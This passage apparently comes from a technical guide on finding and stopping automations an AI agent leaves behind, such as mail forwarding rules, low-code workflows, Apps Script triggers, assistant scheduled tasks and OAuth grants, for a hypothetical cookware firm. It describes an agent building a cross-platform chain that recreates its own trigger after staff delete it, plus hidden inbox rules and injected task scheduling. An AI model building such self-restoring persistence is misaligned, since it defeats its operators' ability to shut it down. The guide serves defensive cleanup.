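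A separate entry, T1564.008, covers email hiding rules. MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection Strategy for Email Hiding Rules* (2025) describes these as inbox rules that automatically delete, move or hide messages. These rules can keep a bank's warning or a supplier's query from the person who would have acted on it.

A rule stays in place after a password change, and the server can still apply it because doing so doesn't require signing in to the mailbox. Ending sessions doesn't stop the rule either, since that only disconnects the people and programs that already have the mailbox open. Disabling the account blocks new sign-ins, but other people can still send mail to the mailbox, and each message can set off the rule.

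Microsoft's response guide treats cutting off access and checking for forwarding as separate tasks. An administrator disables the account and revokes its sessions, then reviews sign-in devices, connected applications and administrative roles, and looks for forwarding in the sixth step. NCSC-FI, Finland's national cyber security centre, also tells victims to check for rules after changing the password and signing out everywhere. The order makes sense because anyone who still has access can recreate a deleted rule.

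After finding one rule, it makes sense to keep looking. *Identify and Remove Suspicious Email Forwarding Rules*, guidance from the US cyber security agency CISA, warns that intruders often leave several ways back in, including automated workflows and mailbox permissions. A purchasing agent could easily leave the same mixture without meaning any harm.

### Listing and removing rules

An administrator with the right role can list and delete the rules in anyone's mailbox, so inbox rules are easier to remove than Graph subscriptions. The firm can shut off the agent's access first and delete its rules afterwards.

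`Get-InboxRule` reads one mailbox at a time, so checking a whole organisation takes a script. *Export Exchange Inbox Rules with Exchange Online PowerShell* (2025) supplies scripts, and the command described in Microsoft 365 Extractor Suite's *Inbox Rules* does the same job through Microsoft Graph. A read-only auditor may not be able to run `Get-InboxRule`, because according to Microsoft's *Get-InboxRule*, it doesn't work for someone with only the Global Reader role or the view-only role for managing Exchange.

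An ordinary listing can miss some rules:

- **Hidden rules.** An intruder can change a rule's properties so that Outlook and most administrative tools don't show it. `Get-InboxRule` includes hidden rules only if the administrator adds the `-IncludeHidden` switch. Office Watch, a site for users of Microsoft Office, found Microsoft's own AI help recommending the command for this purpose without the switch. MITRE also suggests inspecting the mailbox's underlying records with a specialist editor, in case someone has tampered with a rule.
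- **Client-only rules.** Windows OS Hub notes that the command leaves these out. Somebody has to open Outlook to see them.

Nor does the command cover the other settings in the table above.

The audit log records past changes to inbox rules, which the list of current rules doesn't show. Microsoft 365 logs the creation of a rule as `New-InboxRule` and an edit as `Set-InboxRule`, but it logs changes made in desktop Outlook as `UpdateInboxRules`. Elastic's *M365 Exchange Inbox Forwarding Rule Created*, a detection rule for security teams, also covers changes to account-level forwarding and transport rules, and looks for recipients outside the user's domain. A deployer needs the log to find rules that have since been deleted, and the list to find rules created before the log's oldest entry.

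Before deleting anything, an administrator should export the user's rules. Creating, changing or removing a rule through PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line tool, also removes any client-side rules that Outlook has disabled, and the manager might want those back. After the deletion, listing the rules again and sending a test message will show whether the forwarding has stopped, but the bookkeeper will still have the invoices already forwarded.

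Google Workspace, Google's equivalent of Microsoft 365, also lets users and administrators set up forwarding, as the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1114.003 Email Forwarding Rule Mappings* notes. Gmail has separate settings for account-wide forwarding, filters (its name for inbox rules) and delegates. An administrator can read these settings for every user by running a script that calls the Gmail API through a service account authorised to act for anyone in the organisation. Google's user log records when somebody turns on forwarding to an address outside the organisation. Administrators' routing rules, which do a similar job to Exchange's transport rules, are in the admin console and need a separate check.

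### Blocking outside forwarding

Microsoft 365 now blocks automatic forwarding to outside addresses by default, through a setting in its outbound spam policy. If the cookware firm has never changed that setting, the invoice rule may never have worked. If an administrator allowed forwarding so that the bookkeeper could receive invoices, turning the block back on would stop external forwarding for the whole firm.

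Exchange has two other ways to block forwarding. An administrator can refuse it for particular outside domains, or write a transport rule that rejects it. The Exchange team's comparison, last updated in 2023, shows different gaps in each:

| Method of forwarding outside | Spam policy | Domain setting | Transport rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox rule | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Out-of-office rule | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
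| Account-level forwarding | Blocked | Blocked | Not blocked |
| Workflow in Power Automate | Not blocked | Not blocked | Blocked |
| Does the original sender get an error message? | Yes | No | Yes |

Workflows built in Power Automate, Microsoft's automation service, forward mail by sending a new message, so they need a separate control. A November 2026 update to *How to Block Email Forwarding from Power Automate* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2020) confirms that a transport rule can still recognise these messages by labels that Power Automate adds to them, provided the workflow uses Microsoft's Outlook connector.

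According to Microsoft, the spam policy also doesn't affect forwarding between colleagues. A rule that sends invoices to someone in accounts would keep working, and so would anything in that person's mailbox that acts on the invoices.

Blocking automatic forwarding doesn't delete the forwarding rule. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Clamps Down on Automatic Mail Forwarding in Exchange Online* (2020) explains that users can still create forwarding rules under the block, but Exchange rejects the forwarded messages. If an administrator later lifts the block for an unrelated reason, the old rule can start forwarding again. While the block is in place, each supplier who sends an invoice gets an error message about the firm's forwarding policy and may conclude that the invoice didn't arrive.

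Removing the option to create rules is weaker still. An administrator can do this in Outlook on the web, but Red Canary's *Email hiding rule* notes that people can still create rules through PowerShell. The Exchange team adds that hiding the forwarding options leaves existing forwarding in place.

### Telling an agent's rules from its user's

AI assistants already create these rules as an ordinary feature. Since early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot users have been able to ask for an inbox rule in plain language. These rules work like any other Outlook rule and apply only to future mail, according to Cloudscout's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's announcement. Microsoft turned the feature on automatically for eligible users, according to PUPUWEB's *Create and view Outlook rules* (2026), so a firm may have AI-created rules without having decided to allow them.

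When an agent acts with the manager's permissions, the rule it creates is stored in the manager's mailbox alongside the manager's own. The listing command in Microsoft's response guide prints each rule's name, status, recipients and identifier, none of which shows whether a person or a program created it. The rule's content doesn't settle this either, because a fraudster might set up the same forwarding of invoices to an outside address that the cookware firm wanted. An investigator who doesn't know about the agent could mistake its rule for an intruder's, and one who does know could leave an intruder's rule in place because it looks like the agent's.

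Microsoft's *1.1 Glossary*, part of its technical documentation for mail rules, defines a "rule provider" as the client application that creates and maintains a rule. Exchange saves a text string with the rule to identify that application, which might help show where the rule came from. But if an agent creates a rule by operating Outlook, the string would presumably identify Outlook rather than the agent.

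The deployer can get better evidence by having the agent's software log the mailbox, the rule's identifier and the task each time it creates a rule. That log should be kept somewhere that will survive the agent's deletion. Giving the agent a separate application identity also helps where the mail provider's audit log records which application made a change. Exchange allows up to 512 characters in a rule's name, enough for the agent's name, the purpose and a review date. Anyone can edit the name, so it doesn't protect against an intruder, but it would tell the purchasing manager's successor why the bookkeeper is getting the invoices.

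## Automation platforms and scripts that run in a user's cloud account

To stop the agent's copper-ordering workflow, the cookware firm has to find the account that owns it and anything else that could switch it back on.

### How a low-code workflow runs

Low-code platforms let people build workflows by filling in forms instead of writing programs. Zapier calls its workflows Zaps. SuperOffice's *Remove Project Member*, a guide to using the company's customer database with Zapier, shows how to set one up. The user chooses the event that starts the Zap, an action and the account to use for that action, then fills in the details and runs a test.

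When the event occurs, the platform runs the steps in order. A step that uses another service needs a connection, which is a saved sign-in that usually relies on an OAuth grant. The copper workflow has one connection for reading the stock spreadsheet and another for sending mail as the purchasing manager. The platform keeps a run history, and entries dated after the agent's shutdown are good evidence that a workflow is still running.

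n8n is similar software, but a firm can either install it on its own server or rent it as a hosted service. Switching off the firm's server stops an n8n workflow there until somebody restores the server, when n8n starts its active workflows again. A workflow on the hosted service keeps running, as a Zap would. The deployer's inventory therefore needs to record where n8n runs as well as what the workflow does.

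### Zaps after their owner leaves

Removing someone from a Zapier team doesn't necessarily stop that person's Zaps. According to Zapier's *Remove members from your Team or Company account*, the Zaps transfer to another member, by default the account owner. Older "Classic" Zaps that were on stay on. Zapier turns off newer "Next Gen" Zaps until the new owner publishes them, unless the new owner had already published the current version.

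The departing person's shared connections keep working until they expire, as long as the account at the other service still exists. Whoever removes the person either limits private connections to 30 days or lets them last until the other service expires them. If the firm removes people automatically through its central identity system, private connections last up to 30 days and the firm can't change that. A Classic Zap could therefore keep ordering copper for a month after its owner left, or longer with a shared connection.

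The new owner gets a link, valid for seven days, to a list of the transferred connections and Classic Zaps. The list doesn't include Next Gen Zaps, so the firm has to look for those separately. An ordinary administrator can remove a person and delete private connections, but only the account owner or, on an Enterprise account, a super admin can export the list beforehand. It makes sense for one of them to export it and turn off unwanted Zaps before removing anybody.

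Transferring a Zap to a new owner can also break it. If a webhook starts the Zap, the transfer changes the webhook's address, and programs that send to it have to use the new address.

### Power Automate flows without an owner

Microsoft calls a Power Automate workflow a flow, and it calls a flow with no valid owner "orphaned". Microsoft's *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization* warns that an orphaned flow can fail if its connections depend on the departed person's account. A reader's comment on SharePains' *How to handle leavers in Power Automate* (2020) says that in many types of flow, each connection belongs to whoever created the step that uses it, even after the owner shares the flow. So if a purchasing manager built the step that reads a stock sheet and a colleague built the step that sends an order, the manager's departure may break only the first step.

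Zapier gives a number of days for this, but Microsoft's article doesn't. A connection lasts until the service at the other end stops accepting its credential, so the firm should turn the flow off instead of waiting for it to fail. A failing flow can also recover, because a co-owner can repair its connections, according to an earlier version of the article, *How to manage orphan flows when the owner leaves the organization*.

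Administrators can find orphaned flows in the Power Platform admin center by looking for blanks in the Owners column. They can also use the `Get-AdminFlow` command to list every flow a given person created. Microsoft also supplies a script that goes through each flow in an environment (a separate workspace within the organisation) and checks whether any owner or co-owner still exists in the company directory. A disabled account still exists, so the script won't report a flow whose only owner is suspended. The script relies on a module that Microsoft promised to keep working only until March 2025, so an administrator may have to rewrite the script before using it.

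Microsoft has since planned a simpler list of orphaned flows in the admin center. It would show each flow's last owner and the days since it last ran, with options to reassign the flow or turn it off, according to the release plan reproduced in azurecurve's *New Functionality In Microsoft Power Automate 2024 Wave 2* (2024).

Reassigning a flow to a new owner keeps it running. Microsoft's *Change owner of a solution flow* explains that a scheduled or automatic flow then runs under the new owner's licence. This works only for flows in a "solution", Microsoft's package for related apps and flows. For any other flow, the new owner has to import an exported copy, and somebody should then delete the original so that the two copies don't both order the firm's copper.

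Microsoft's *Power Automate* (2026) announced that owners, co-owners and environment administrators can restore a flow up to 21 days after it is deleted, starting with a public preview in June 2026.

There is little evidence on how common ownerless workflows are. Duizendstra, answering a question on a forum for Google script developers, reported seeing "lots of orphaned scripts/documents in organisations" but gave no count. A firm can count its own orphaned flows with Microsoft's script, but the count may leave out every flow its agents made. If the cookware agent signed in as the purchasing manager, the script would not count its flow as orphaned, because the manager is a valid owner who still works there.

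Giving the agent its own account makes its flows easier to find, because an administrator can search for everything that account created. Searching by creator is safer than relying on the list of orphaned flows, which can miss abandoned ones. Kodagoda's *Prevent orphan flows by automatically assigning admin account as co-owner* describes a flow that adds chosen co-owners to every new personal flow. Having co-owners helps a firm keep useful flows running, but it also means that an abandoned flow never counts as orphaned.

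### A trigger in Google Apps Script

Google Apps Script runs small programs in a user's Google account. It is on by default for everyone in an organisation, and Google (2026) made it a core Workspace service in June, with the support and data protection terms that this brings. Suppose the cookware agent had written its stock check as a script. One line would schedule it:

`ScriptApp.newTrigger('checkStock').timeBased().everyHours(1).create();`

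This line creates a time-driven trigger that runs the function `checkStock` every hour. An event-driven trigger could instead run it whenever somebody edits the stock spreadsheet. Google's *Class ScriptApp* calls both kinds "installable" triggers, and a script needs the user's permission to manage them.

An agent may need a person's help to create its first trigger in Google Apps Script. Glama's *Apps Script MCP* describes a tool that lets AI agents write these scripts. Google's programming interface can't create triggers directly, so the tool generates a setup function for the user to run once. The firm can review the code before the user runs it, but once the user has approved the script, it can create more triggers by itself.

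An Apps Script trigger runs as the person who created it, here the purchasing manager. An organisation may require people to sign in again every 12 hours, but Google doesn't apply that rule to Apps Script, because nobody is present to sign in when a trigger runs the script. The manager can end the script's access from the permissions page of their Google account.

Google limits each user to 20 triggers per script and each run to six minutes. A user's triggered runs can take a total of six hours a day on a Workspace account, or 90 minutes on a consumer account. A ten-second stock check every hour uses four minutes a day, so these limits would not stop it. If a script exceeds a daily quota, its runs fail until the quota resets, and then it can continue.

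The manager's colleagues can't manage this trigger even if they can edit the script, because Google doesn't share triggers between collaborators. The command that lists a project's triggers returns only those of the person running it. Google's sample code for deleting "all triggers in the current project" uses that command, so it leaves everyone else's in place. Wells (2020), in *View any trigger execution of any user of your add-on*, found that an add-on's owner could see other people's triggers labelled only as "Other User".

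The manager's "My Executions" page is a better place to look. According to Google, it lists past and current runs, including runs under the manager's account in projects the manager can't open. It also shows whether a time or an event started each run. Administrators get less detail about triggers. Google gives them a log of actions on script files and daily totals of users and projects.

**Sharing.** Anyone who can edit the script can change what the manager's trigger does. If a colleague rewrites `checkStock`, the next hourly run uses the new code with the manager's permissions. Google asks for fresh authorisation only if the code needs services that the manager hasn't approved. *Create installable triggers for other user* (Sen, 2023) reported that a trigger stopped running once its creator could no longer edit the spreadsheet.

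When a script's owner leaves, transferring the file to someone else doesn't transfer its triggers. In *Trigger ownership problems* (2020), Alistair George described moving a script from a church's account to a personal one. The new owner could see the old triggers but not change them, while the church could no longer edit the script or see its own triggers. Google recommends keeping scripts in a shared drive, where the group owns the files. This lets colleagues keep maintaining the code, but each trigger still belongs to whoever created it.

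**Suspension.** Google's *Suspend a user temporarily* lists the effects on mail, calendars and files but doesn't mention script triggers. If an administrator deletes the account and transfers its files, Google keeps it suspended until the transfer finishes. Duizendstra assumed that a script would stop once its owner's account was gone, without having tested it. An administrator who needs to be sure should use a control that Google documents as stopping scripts:

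| Action | Documented effect on scripts |
|---|---|
| Turn off Apps Script for one user | Blocks scripts and triggers for that user, but colleagues with access can still run the user's scripts |
| Turn off only Drive and Docs | Users can't open their scripts, but existing scripts keep running |
| Delete the script's Google Cloud project | Stops every run of that script |
| Terminate a run from the dashboard | Stops a run in progress |

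The first two rows come from Google's *Turn Apps Script on or off for users*, which warns that changes can take up to 24 hours. Google describes the triggers as blocked, not deleted, so the firm should expect them to resume if someone turns Apps Script back on. Older advice, such as Google's *Turn off Apps Script*, is no longer reliable. It dates from when administrators could turn off Apps Script only by turning off Drive, and scheduled scripts kept running even then.

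### Workflows that start or create others

Deleting the trigger a user can see doesn't always stop a script. Astorino (2023), in *Google app script trigger running even after being deleted*, reported that a script kept running every day after its owner deleted the trigger, disabled the related code and removed the script's access to the account. The post doesn't establish the cause, but one possibility is that a second person had a trigger on the same script.

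A chain is a set of workflows in which one starts, creates or changes another. One workflow can start another simply by sending a message to its web address or adding a row to a spreadsheet the other one checks. When a script changes a Google sheet, Google doesn't run the sheet's edit triggers, but a Zap that checks the sheet for new rows will still find a row the script added.

Scripts can also schedule their own later runs. Google (2012) let scripts create triggers from their own code, and gave the example of a run scheduled one year ahead. TriggerApp, a code library listed on Ecosyste.ms, can have a script install its next trigger after each run. If the manager deletes the visible trigger while such a script is running, the script creates another before it finishes. The manager should therefore terminate the run first, then delete any remaining trigger.

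### A chain that restores itself

Suppose the cookware agent noticed that its hourly stock check sometimes disappeared because people tidied up the trigger list. It might reasonably add a safeguard on a second platform:

1. Every hour, the Apps Script trigger runs `checkStock`, which emails an order to the copper supplier if stock is low.
2. Every morning at six, a Zap sends a message to the script's web app, a version of the script that other programs can reach at a web address.
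3. The message runs a function called `doPost`, which looks for the hourly trigger and creates it again if it is missing.

The third step is possible because `doPost`, described in Google's *Simple Triggers*, runs whenever a program sends this kind of message to the web app. The agent can set the web app to run as the script's owner and accept messages from anyone. Zapier then needs no connection to the manager's Google account, so deleting all the manager's connections at Zapier won't stop the Zap.

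If the firm deletes the hourly trigger on Friday afternoon, it is back by Saturday morning. The Zap's history shows only a successful message to a Google address, which looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the script does. Removing the manager from the Zapier team may not help either, because a Classic Zap stays on under its new owner.

The firm has to stop whatever restores the hourly trigger before deleting the trigger itself. It should turn off the Zap and then withdraw the web app, in case another workflow also sends messages to it. Editing `doPost` isn't enough, because a published web app keeps running the code its owner last deployed. The firm can then terminate any run in progress and delete the trigger. If the script could also turn the Zap back on, the firm would need to stop each from restoring the other before deleting either.

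Deleting the script's Cloud project is simpler if the firm doesn't need the script for anything else. That stops the web app and the hourly check, including any triggers that colleagues created. The Zap will keep sending its morning message until somebody turns it off, but the script will no longer respond.

The firm should then check the trigger list and the run history after the Zap would next have run, which for this chain is six the next morning. A week without runs does not rule out a run that a script has scheduled for next year, so the firm also needs to read the code and check the triggers of everyone who has had access to the script.

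## Scheduled and event-triggered tasks in AI assistants

The cookware firm's Monday task, which requests prices from suppliers, is a hosted trigger like the copper workflow, but it starts a new run of an AI model. The assistant company stores a written instruction, called a prompt, and each week starts the model with that prompt and a connection to the purchasing manager's mail.

A task defined by a prompt is harder to predict than a workflow with its steps written out. If the agent wrote "ask our copper suppliers for prices and deal with any replies", the model might send three short emails one Monday and accept an offer the following Monday because a supplier has set a deadline. The run history shows only what the task has done so far, so the firm also has to check which accounts the task can use.

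### Creating a task in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all create a scheduled task from a request in conversation. OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks* suggests doing a job once in a chat and then telling ChatGPT when to repeat it. The user doesn't have to mention a schedule. In an example in OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a user asks to be told when a package arrives, and ChatGPT sets up an hourly check of the user's Gmail.

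Claude's version runs Claude Code, a coding agent, on machines that Anthropic manages. Anthropic calls it a cloud scheduled task and used to call it a routine. A user can create one by filling in a form, describing the task in a chat or typing `/schedule` in Claude Code. That command doesn't work inside a cloud session, so a scheduled run can't use it to schedule others. An organisation can also route these runs to its own servers. The task then behaves like a callback trigger, because no work follows if those servers are off.

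In Gemini, a user can create a time-based schedule with a form, but Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* says that event-triggered schedules must be created in a conversation. Google launched the feature as Gemini Spark in May 2026. In July, it extended Spark to Pro subscribers in the United States, according to Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026). Kerns (2026) reported in *Assigning tasks to Gemini just got a little easier* that by October Google had replaced the Spark label in the app with a "Task" button and a "Scheduled" menu entry. Steele (2026) reported in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* that on 17 November Google made the feature free in six countries and let it call businesses, book appointments and make purchases. Google's help pages still call the feature Spark and describe it as being for paying subscribers.

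Staff who follow a shutdown checklist to "Spark" or "Routines" may therefore find that the menu no longer exists. They may also need to check a second list, because Google treats "scheduled actions" in ordinary Gemini chats as a separate feature, and OpenAI keeps the automations in Codex, its coding agent, separate from ChatGPT's scheduled tasks.

The companies' help pages gave these limits in early December 2026:

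| | ChatGPT | Claude cloud tasks | Gemini Spark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times | Once a day on the free plan; up to hourly on eligible paid plans | Once, or repeating up to hourly | Once, or repeating from hourly to yearly |
| Events | New Gmail or Slack messages; GitHub pull requests (proposed code changes) | GitHub events; calls to the task's own web address | Mail that matches a Gmail filter; developments on a chosen topic |
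| Active tasks | 3 on Free and Go, 5 on Plus, 10 on Business and Edu, 15 on Pro and Enterprise | No total given | 50 schedules |
| Runs | For event-triggered tasks together, 30 an hour and 720 a day | For calls, 30 an hour per task and 100 an hour per account; GitHub events also have hourly caps | 15 tasks running at once |

These limits won't stop a forgotten task from running. ChatGPT's daily cap is 24 times its hourly cap, so a task could run at the full hourly rate all day without exceeding the daily cap. The cookware firm's Monday task runs 52 times a year, which is within the limits in every column of the table.

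### Access to accounts and pauses for approval

A new Claude cloud task can read and write through all of its user's connectors unless the user removes some. Connectors are Anthropic's name for links to services such as Slack. A task that needs only a supplier list might therefore also be able to message the whole firm. Its actions appear under the user's name, with code changes carrying the user's GitHub identity and messages coming from the user's linked accounts. The task's cloud environment can also hold keys to other services, so the task may still have access to them after the user removes every connector.

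ChatGPT tasks can read and act through connected apps as far as the user's permissions allow, and a workspace administrator can restrict those permissions. Gemini can draw on Gmail, Calendar and other connected apps, and on websites where the user has signed in. According to Google's help pages, Spark is available only for personal Google accounts. If the purchasing manager set up the Monday task in Spark, the firm's administrators probably couldn't list or stop it themselves and would have to ask the manager to do so.

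All three companies make some actions wait for a person's approval. A ChatGPT task may pause before it sends a message or changes data in another service. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* describes confirmation requests before Gemini sends messages, makes purchases or submits web forms. Google adds that its safeguards don't guarantee protection, and that someone who is offline when a scheduled task runs may be unable to stop an unintended action.

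Claude's cloud runs normally start in "auto mode", in which a second model allows or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for the user. A run still stops for a person in some cases, such as when a rule requires asking about an action or the second model has repeatedly blocked actions. Anthropic doesn't treat the stored prompt as consent to anything during the run, because a trigger firing shows only that somebody saved the prompt earlier.

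Unanswered approval requests can also be left over. Suppose the Monday task drafts an order and stops for approval on the first Monday after the shutdown. Three weeks later, the manager's successor finds the request, assumes it is current and approves it. The supplier then gets an order based on an old price. When the firm lists the agent's tasks, it should also look for waiting requests and refuse them before anyone takes over the account.

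### Pausing and deleting tasks

Deleting a conversation affects its scheduled tasks differently across assistants. ChatGPT pauses the task, and the user can resume it later from the Scheduled page. Gemini deletes every schedule in the conversation. Claude starts a new session for each run, and the user has to delete the task from its own menu.

Users can also share a ChatGPT task as a link, which contains a snapshot of its title, instructions, schedule and time zone. Someone who opens the link can schedule a separate copy in their own account, using their own app connections. Deleting the original chat does not delete the link. Deleting the link stops others from opening it but does not remove copies people have already made. OpenAI advises users to delete their links before deleting their account.

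Suppose a clerk at the cookware firm copied the Monday task to cover the manager's holiday. Even if the firm deletes the manager's task and the link, suppliers will still get a price request every Monday, now from the clerk's address. The snapshot doesn't include the creator's name, so it doesn't connect the clerk's copy to the manager. If the manager shared the task from a business workspace, only members of that workspace could open the link, which narrows the search for copies. Anyone can view a link shared from a personal account.

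OpenAI leaves scheduled tasks and their shared links out of personal data exports, so an export can't show whether an account has any. OpenAI includes scheduled tasks in its Compliance API, an interface for enterprise customers, but not the shared links or their snapshots. A firm without an enterprise plan has to open the Scheduled page in each person's account to find the tasks.

Anthropic gives employers a quicker way to stop all cloud scheduled tasks. The Owner of a Team or Enterprise organisation can turn the feature off for all members, which stops existing tasks from running and prevents new ones. This is useful in an emergency because each task belongs to one member's account and isn't shared with colleagues. Anthropic describes the existing tasks as stopped, not deleted, so the firm should have each member delete unwanted tasks before the Owner turns the feature back on.

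When a user disconnects GitHub, a Claude task that depends on it skips its runs for up to 72 hours. If the user reconnects within that time, the task resumes without further action. After 72 hours, the task turns off and the user has to turn it back on. For example, a developer who disconnects GitHub on Friday evening and reconnects it on Monday morning for another job also restarts the task.

Gemini schedules restart even more easily. Turning Spark off pauses them, and turning it back on resumes them automatically, no matter how much time has passed. A manager who turns it back on to try the new phone-calling feature could restart a scheduled price request from the spring. Claude users have to turn their tasks back on themselves after a paused subscription becomes active again. With Gemini, it is safer to delete the schedules before turning Spark off.

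Turning Spark off also deletes the sign-ins saved in its remote browser, which runs on Google's machines. A resumed schedule that needs a supplier's website may therefore stop until someone signs in again. A schedule that needs only the connected Gmail account would not have this problem.

Gemini has two stop buttons with different effects. The one in the Chrome side panel stops Gemini from browsing in the user's own browser, but Gemini may continue the task in the remote browser or with another tool. To cancel the whole task, the user has to press Stop in the Spark text box. Closing the laptop isn't a reliable substitute. According to Google's schedules page, Spark runs in the cloud and continues when the user's device is off, but Google's main help page lists a switched-off device as a reason schedules won't run, so it is safer for the firm to assume that they will.

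After stopping a task, the firm needs to read its run history carefully. Claude labels a run "Succeeded" if the session ended without a reported failure, even if Claude couldn't do the work. If somebody later archives the session, the label changes to "Cancelled", so a run marked "Cancelled" may have already emailed every supplier. The firm can only find this out from the transcript. A missing run is also weak evidence that a task is gone, because Gemini skips a scheduled run if the account has reached its usage limit or already has 15 tasks running.

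### Unrequested tasks and inactive tasks

Some tasks start without a user requesting them. When a user connects a financial account to ChatGPT Finances, OpenAI may create a task called "Weekly finances update". It has also added the task for some existing users and sent them a one-time notification. Users can pause or delete the task from the Scheduled page.

A weekly summary of spending is fairly harmless, but it means that a deployer can't rely on the agent's own log to find every task. If the cookware agent connected the firm's card account to look up a payment, it might have left a weekly task that it never requested and so never recorded. Similarly, the user in the package example asked for one piece of news and got an hourly check. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) warn in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* that hostile content can also lead an agent to schedule work. The firm should therefore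 compare the agent's log with the task list in the assistant account and ask about anything that appears only in the list.

OpenAI also says that inactive ChatGPT tasks "may pause automatically", but it doesn't define inactivity or say how long it must last. Inactivity could mean that no events have arrived, or that the user has stopped opening the results. The Monday task produces emails and replies every week, so it may never count as inactive, however long the manager ignores it.

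A ChatGPT task continues until OpenAI decides that it is inactive, and even then anyone with access to the account can resume it. This safeguard is much weaker than a lease with a known end date. It will probably stop some abandoned tasks, but a deployer can't rely on it in a shutdown plan.

An agent can also give a task a firmer end. ChatGPT's monitoring tasks stop when a defined condition occurs, such as the package arriving, and one-off tasks in Claude turn off after they run. For the price requests, the agent could have scheduled four one-off runs and asked the manager each month whether to schedule four more. Answering would take the manager a minute a month, and a forgotten task would send only a few more emails before it stopped.

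### Starting a run with a token

A Claude cloud task can have its own web address, and a program starts a run by sending a message there with the task's token. The token works for anyone who has it. Anthropic's *Trigger a routine through the API* suggests uses such as having a monitoring system start an investigation when a website fails. The cookware firm's agent might have given the address and token to its automation platform, so that low stock triggers both an order and a Claude run.

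Pausing the schedule in the manager's account also stops these calls, because a paused task rejects them. But if someone resumes the task, the platform can start it again with the same token until the user deletes the token, which removes the API trigger immediately, or generates a new one, which cancels the old. Anthropic offers no API for managing tokens, so a cleanup script can't delete or replace them, and somebody has to sign in to the website to do it.

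Anthropic limits each token to starting one task, so a stolen token gives no access to the account's data or to other tasks. The caller can attach up to 65,536 characters of text, which Claude receives marked as untrusted, with a direction not to follow instructions in it unless the task's prompt says otherwise. Many useful prompts will refer to that text, for example because a monitoring system uses it to describe a fault. The protection therefore depends on how carefully the user wrote the prompt.

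A stranger with the token could still start the task 30 times an hour, or 720 times a day, if the account's other limits allowed it. Each run uses the subscription's allowance, and if the organisation has turned on usage credits, runs beyond the allowance continue at a metered charge. Anthropic creates a new session for every successful call and offers no way to mark two calls as the same request, so a system that resends a call after losing the reply will start the work twice. For a task that orders copper, the prompt should tell Claude to check for an existing order first.

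OpenAI has a similar trigger for ChatGPT workspace agents, which members of an organisation can build and share. An outside system can start one with an access token, which belongs to a person rather than a task. OpenAI says the call fails if that person isn't allowed to run the agent, so the organisation can stop the calls by withdrawing the person's access to the agent, without finding the token. However, a stolen token presumably works for every such agent its owner may run, provided the thief knows each agent's trigger ID.

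### Tasks that return when a session resumes

Coding agents can also schedule tasks on the user's own computer. These tasks can restart work on a machine that the deployer believes has no scheduled tasks left. In Claude Code, a user can ask for a prompt to run every hour within a session. Closing the session stops the prompt, but the schedule may come back if the user later resumes the saved session.

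In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that a scheduled task in Claude Code 2.1.289 persisted when they resumed a session, but the session's permission mode, the setting that determines which actions need approval, did not. The task didn't fire in their tests, which ran the program without its interactive interface, so the results don't show that it would run in ordinary use.

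Anthropic documents this as intended behaviour. When a session is resumed, Claude Code restores its scheduled tasks, except those that have expired and one-off tasks whose time has passed. Recurring tasks expire seven days after creation, after one last run. Suppose a developer at the cookware firm asks on a Wednesday for an hourly check of suppliers' quotes and closes the session on Friday. If a colleague resumes the session on Monday to read the conversation, the check restarts at its next scheduled time and continues until Wednesday. If the colleague resumes it on Thursday instead, the check does not restart, because the task has expired.

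The colleague can avoid the problem by setting `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_CRON=1` in the computer's environment before resuming, which turns off the scheduler and stops tasks already on it. The colleague may also want to check that the session really closed, because a user can move a session to the background, where its repeating tasks continue without a terminal window.

Claude's desktop app has another kind of local task, which runs only while the app is open and the computer is awake. When the app starts, it checks for runs missed in the past seven days and, according to Anthropic, makes one catch-up run for each task that missed any. Someone who opens the app on a laptop from a discontinued project to check for tasks the agent left behind may therefore start one.

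The app stores each task's prompt in a text file, `SKILL.md`, in a folder named after the task, and edits to the file take effect at the next run. An investigator can copy the file as a record and replace the prompt with a harmless one before opening the app, then delete the task from its page there. The folder stays on the disk, and somebody has to remove it by hand if the prompt contains anything confidential.

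## App-to-app access grants: finding and revoking them

The copper workflow and the Monday price request both reach the purchasing manager's mailbox through OAuth grants. The manager approved each grant once, months ago, or the agent approved it while working in the manager's browser. Removing a grant can stop a program that the firm can't switch off directly, but the firm has to find the grant first, and some of the program's work may continue anyway.

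### From consent to refresh token

Connecting the automation platform to the manager's mailbox takes five steps:

1. The platform sends the manager's browser to the mail provider with a list of the permissions it wants, called scopes, such as reading and sending mail.
2. The manager signs in at the provider and clicks "Allow". The provider records this consent as a grant.
3. The provider sends the browser back to the platform with an authorisation code, which works once and expires within minutes.
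4. The platform's server sends the code directly to the provider, with proof of the platform's identity, and receives an access token and usually a refresh token.
5. The platform presents the access token whenever it reads or sends mail. When that token expires, often after about an hour, the platform uses the refresh token to get another. It can continue like this for months without the manager.

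The firm's network may carry traffic from the first three steps, because they involve the manager's browser. The last two steps run directly between the platform and the mail provider, so the firm's firewall would record at most a short visit to two ordinary websites. It would record nothing if the manager clicked "Allow" on a phone at home. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that lost data through a stolen grant, acknowledges that logs of traffic between two third parties can be hard to capture.

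Someone may also have tricked the user into approving a grant. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (2026) describes attackers who, since late 2025, have sent malicious links to prominent people, their relatives and their acquaintances. The technique abuses OAuth's consent step, so the attacker doesn't need the victim's password.

### What a revocation request does

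*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard way for a program to give up a token. The program sends the token to the provider, which checks that it issued the token to that program and then cancels it. The cookware firm can't revoke the automation platform's tokens this way, because only the platform can send the request. The manager or an administrator has to remove the grant at the mail provider instead.

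If the agent has its own registration with the provider, the firm can send the revocation request itself, but it should send the refresh token. A provider that can cancel access tokens should then cancel all those issued under the same grant. If the firm sends an access token instead, the provider doesn't have to cancel the refresh token, so a cleanup script that revokes only an access token may leave the program able to fetch a new one.

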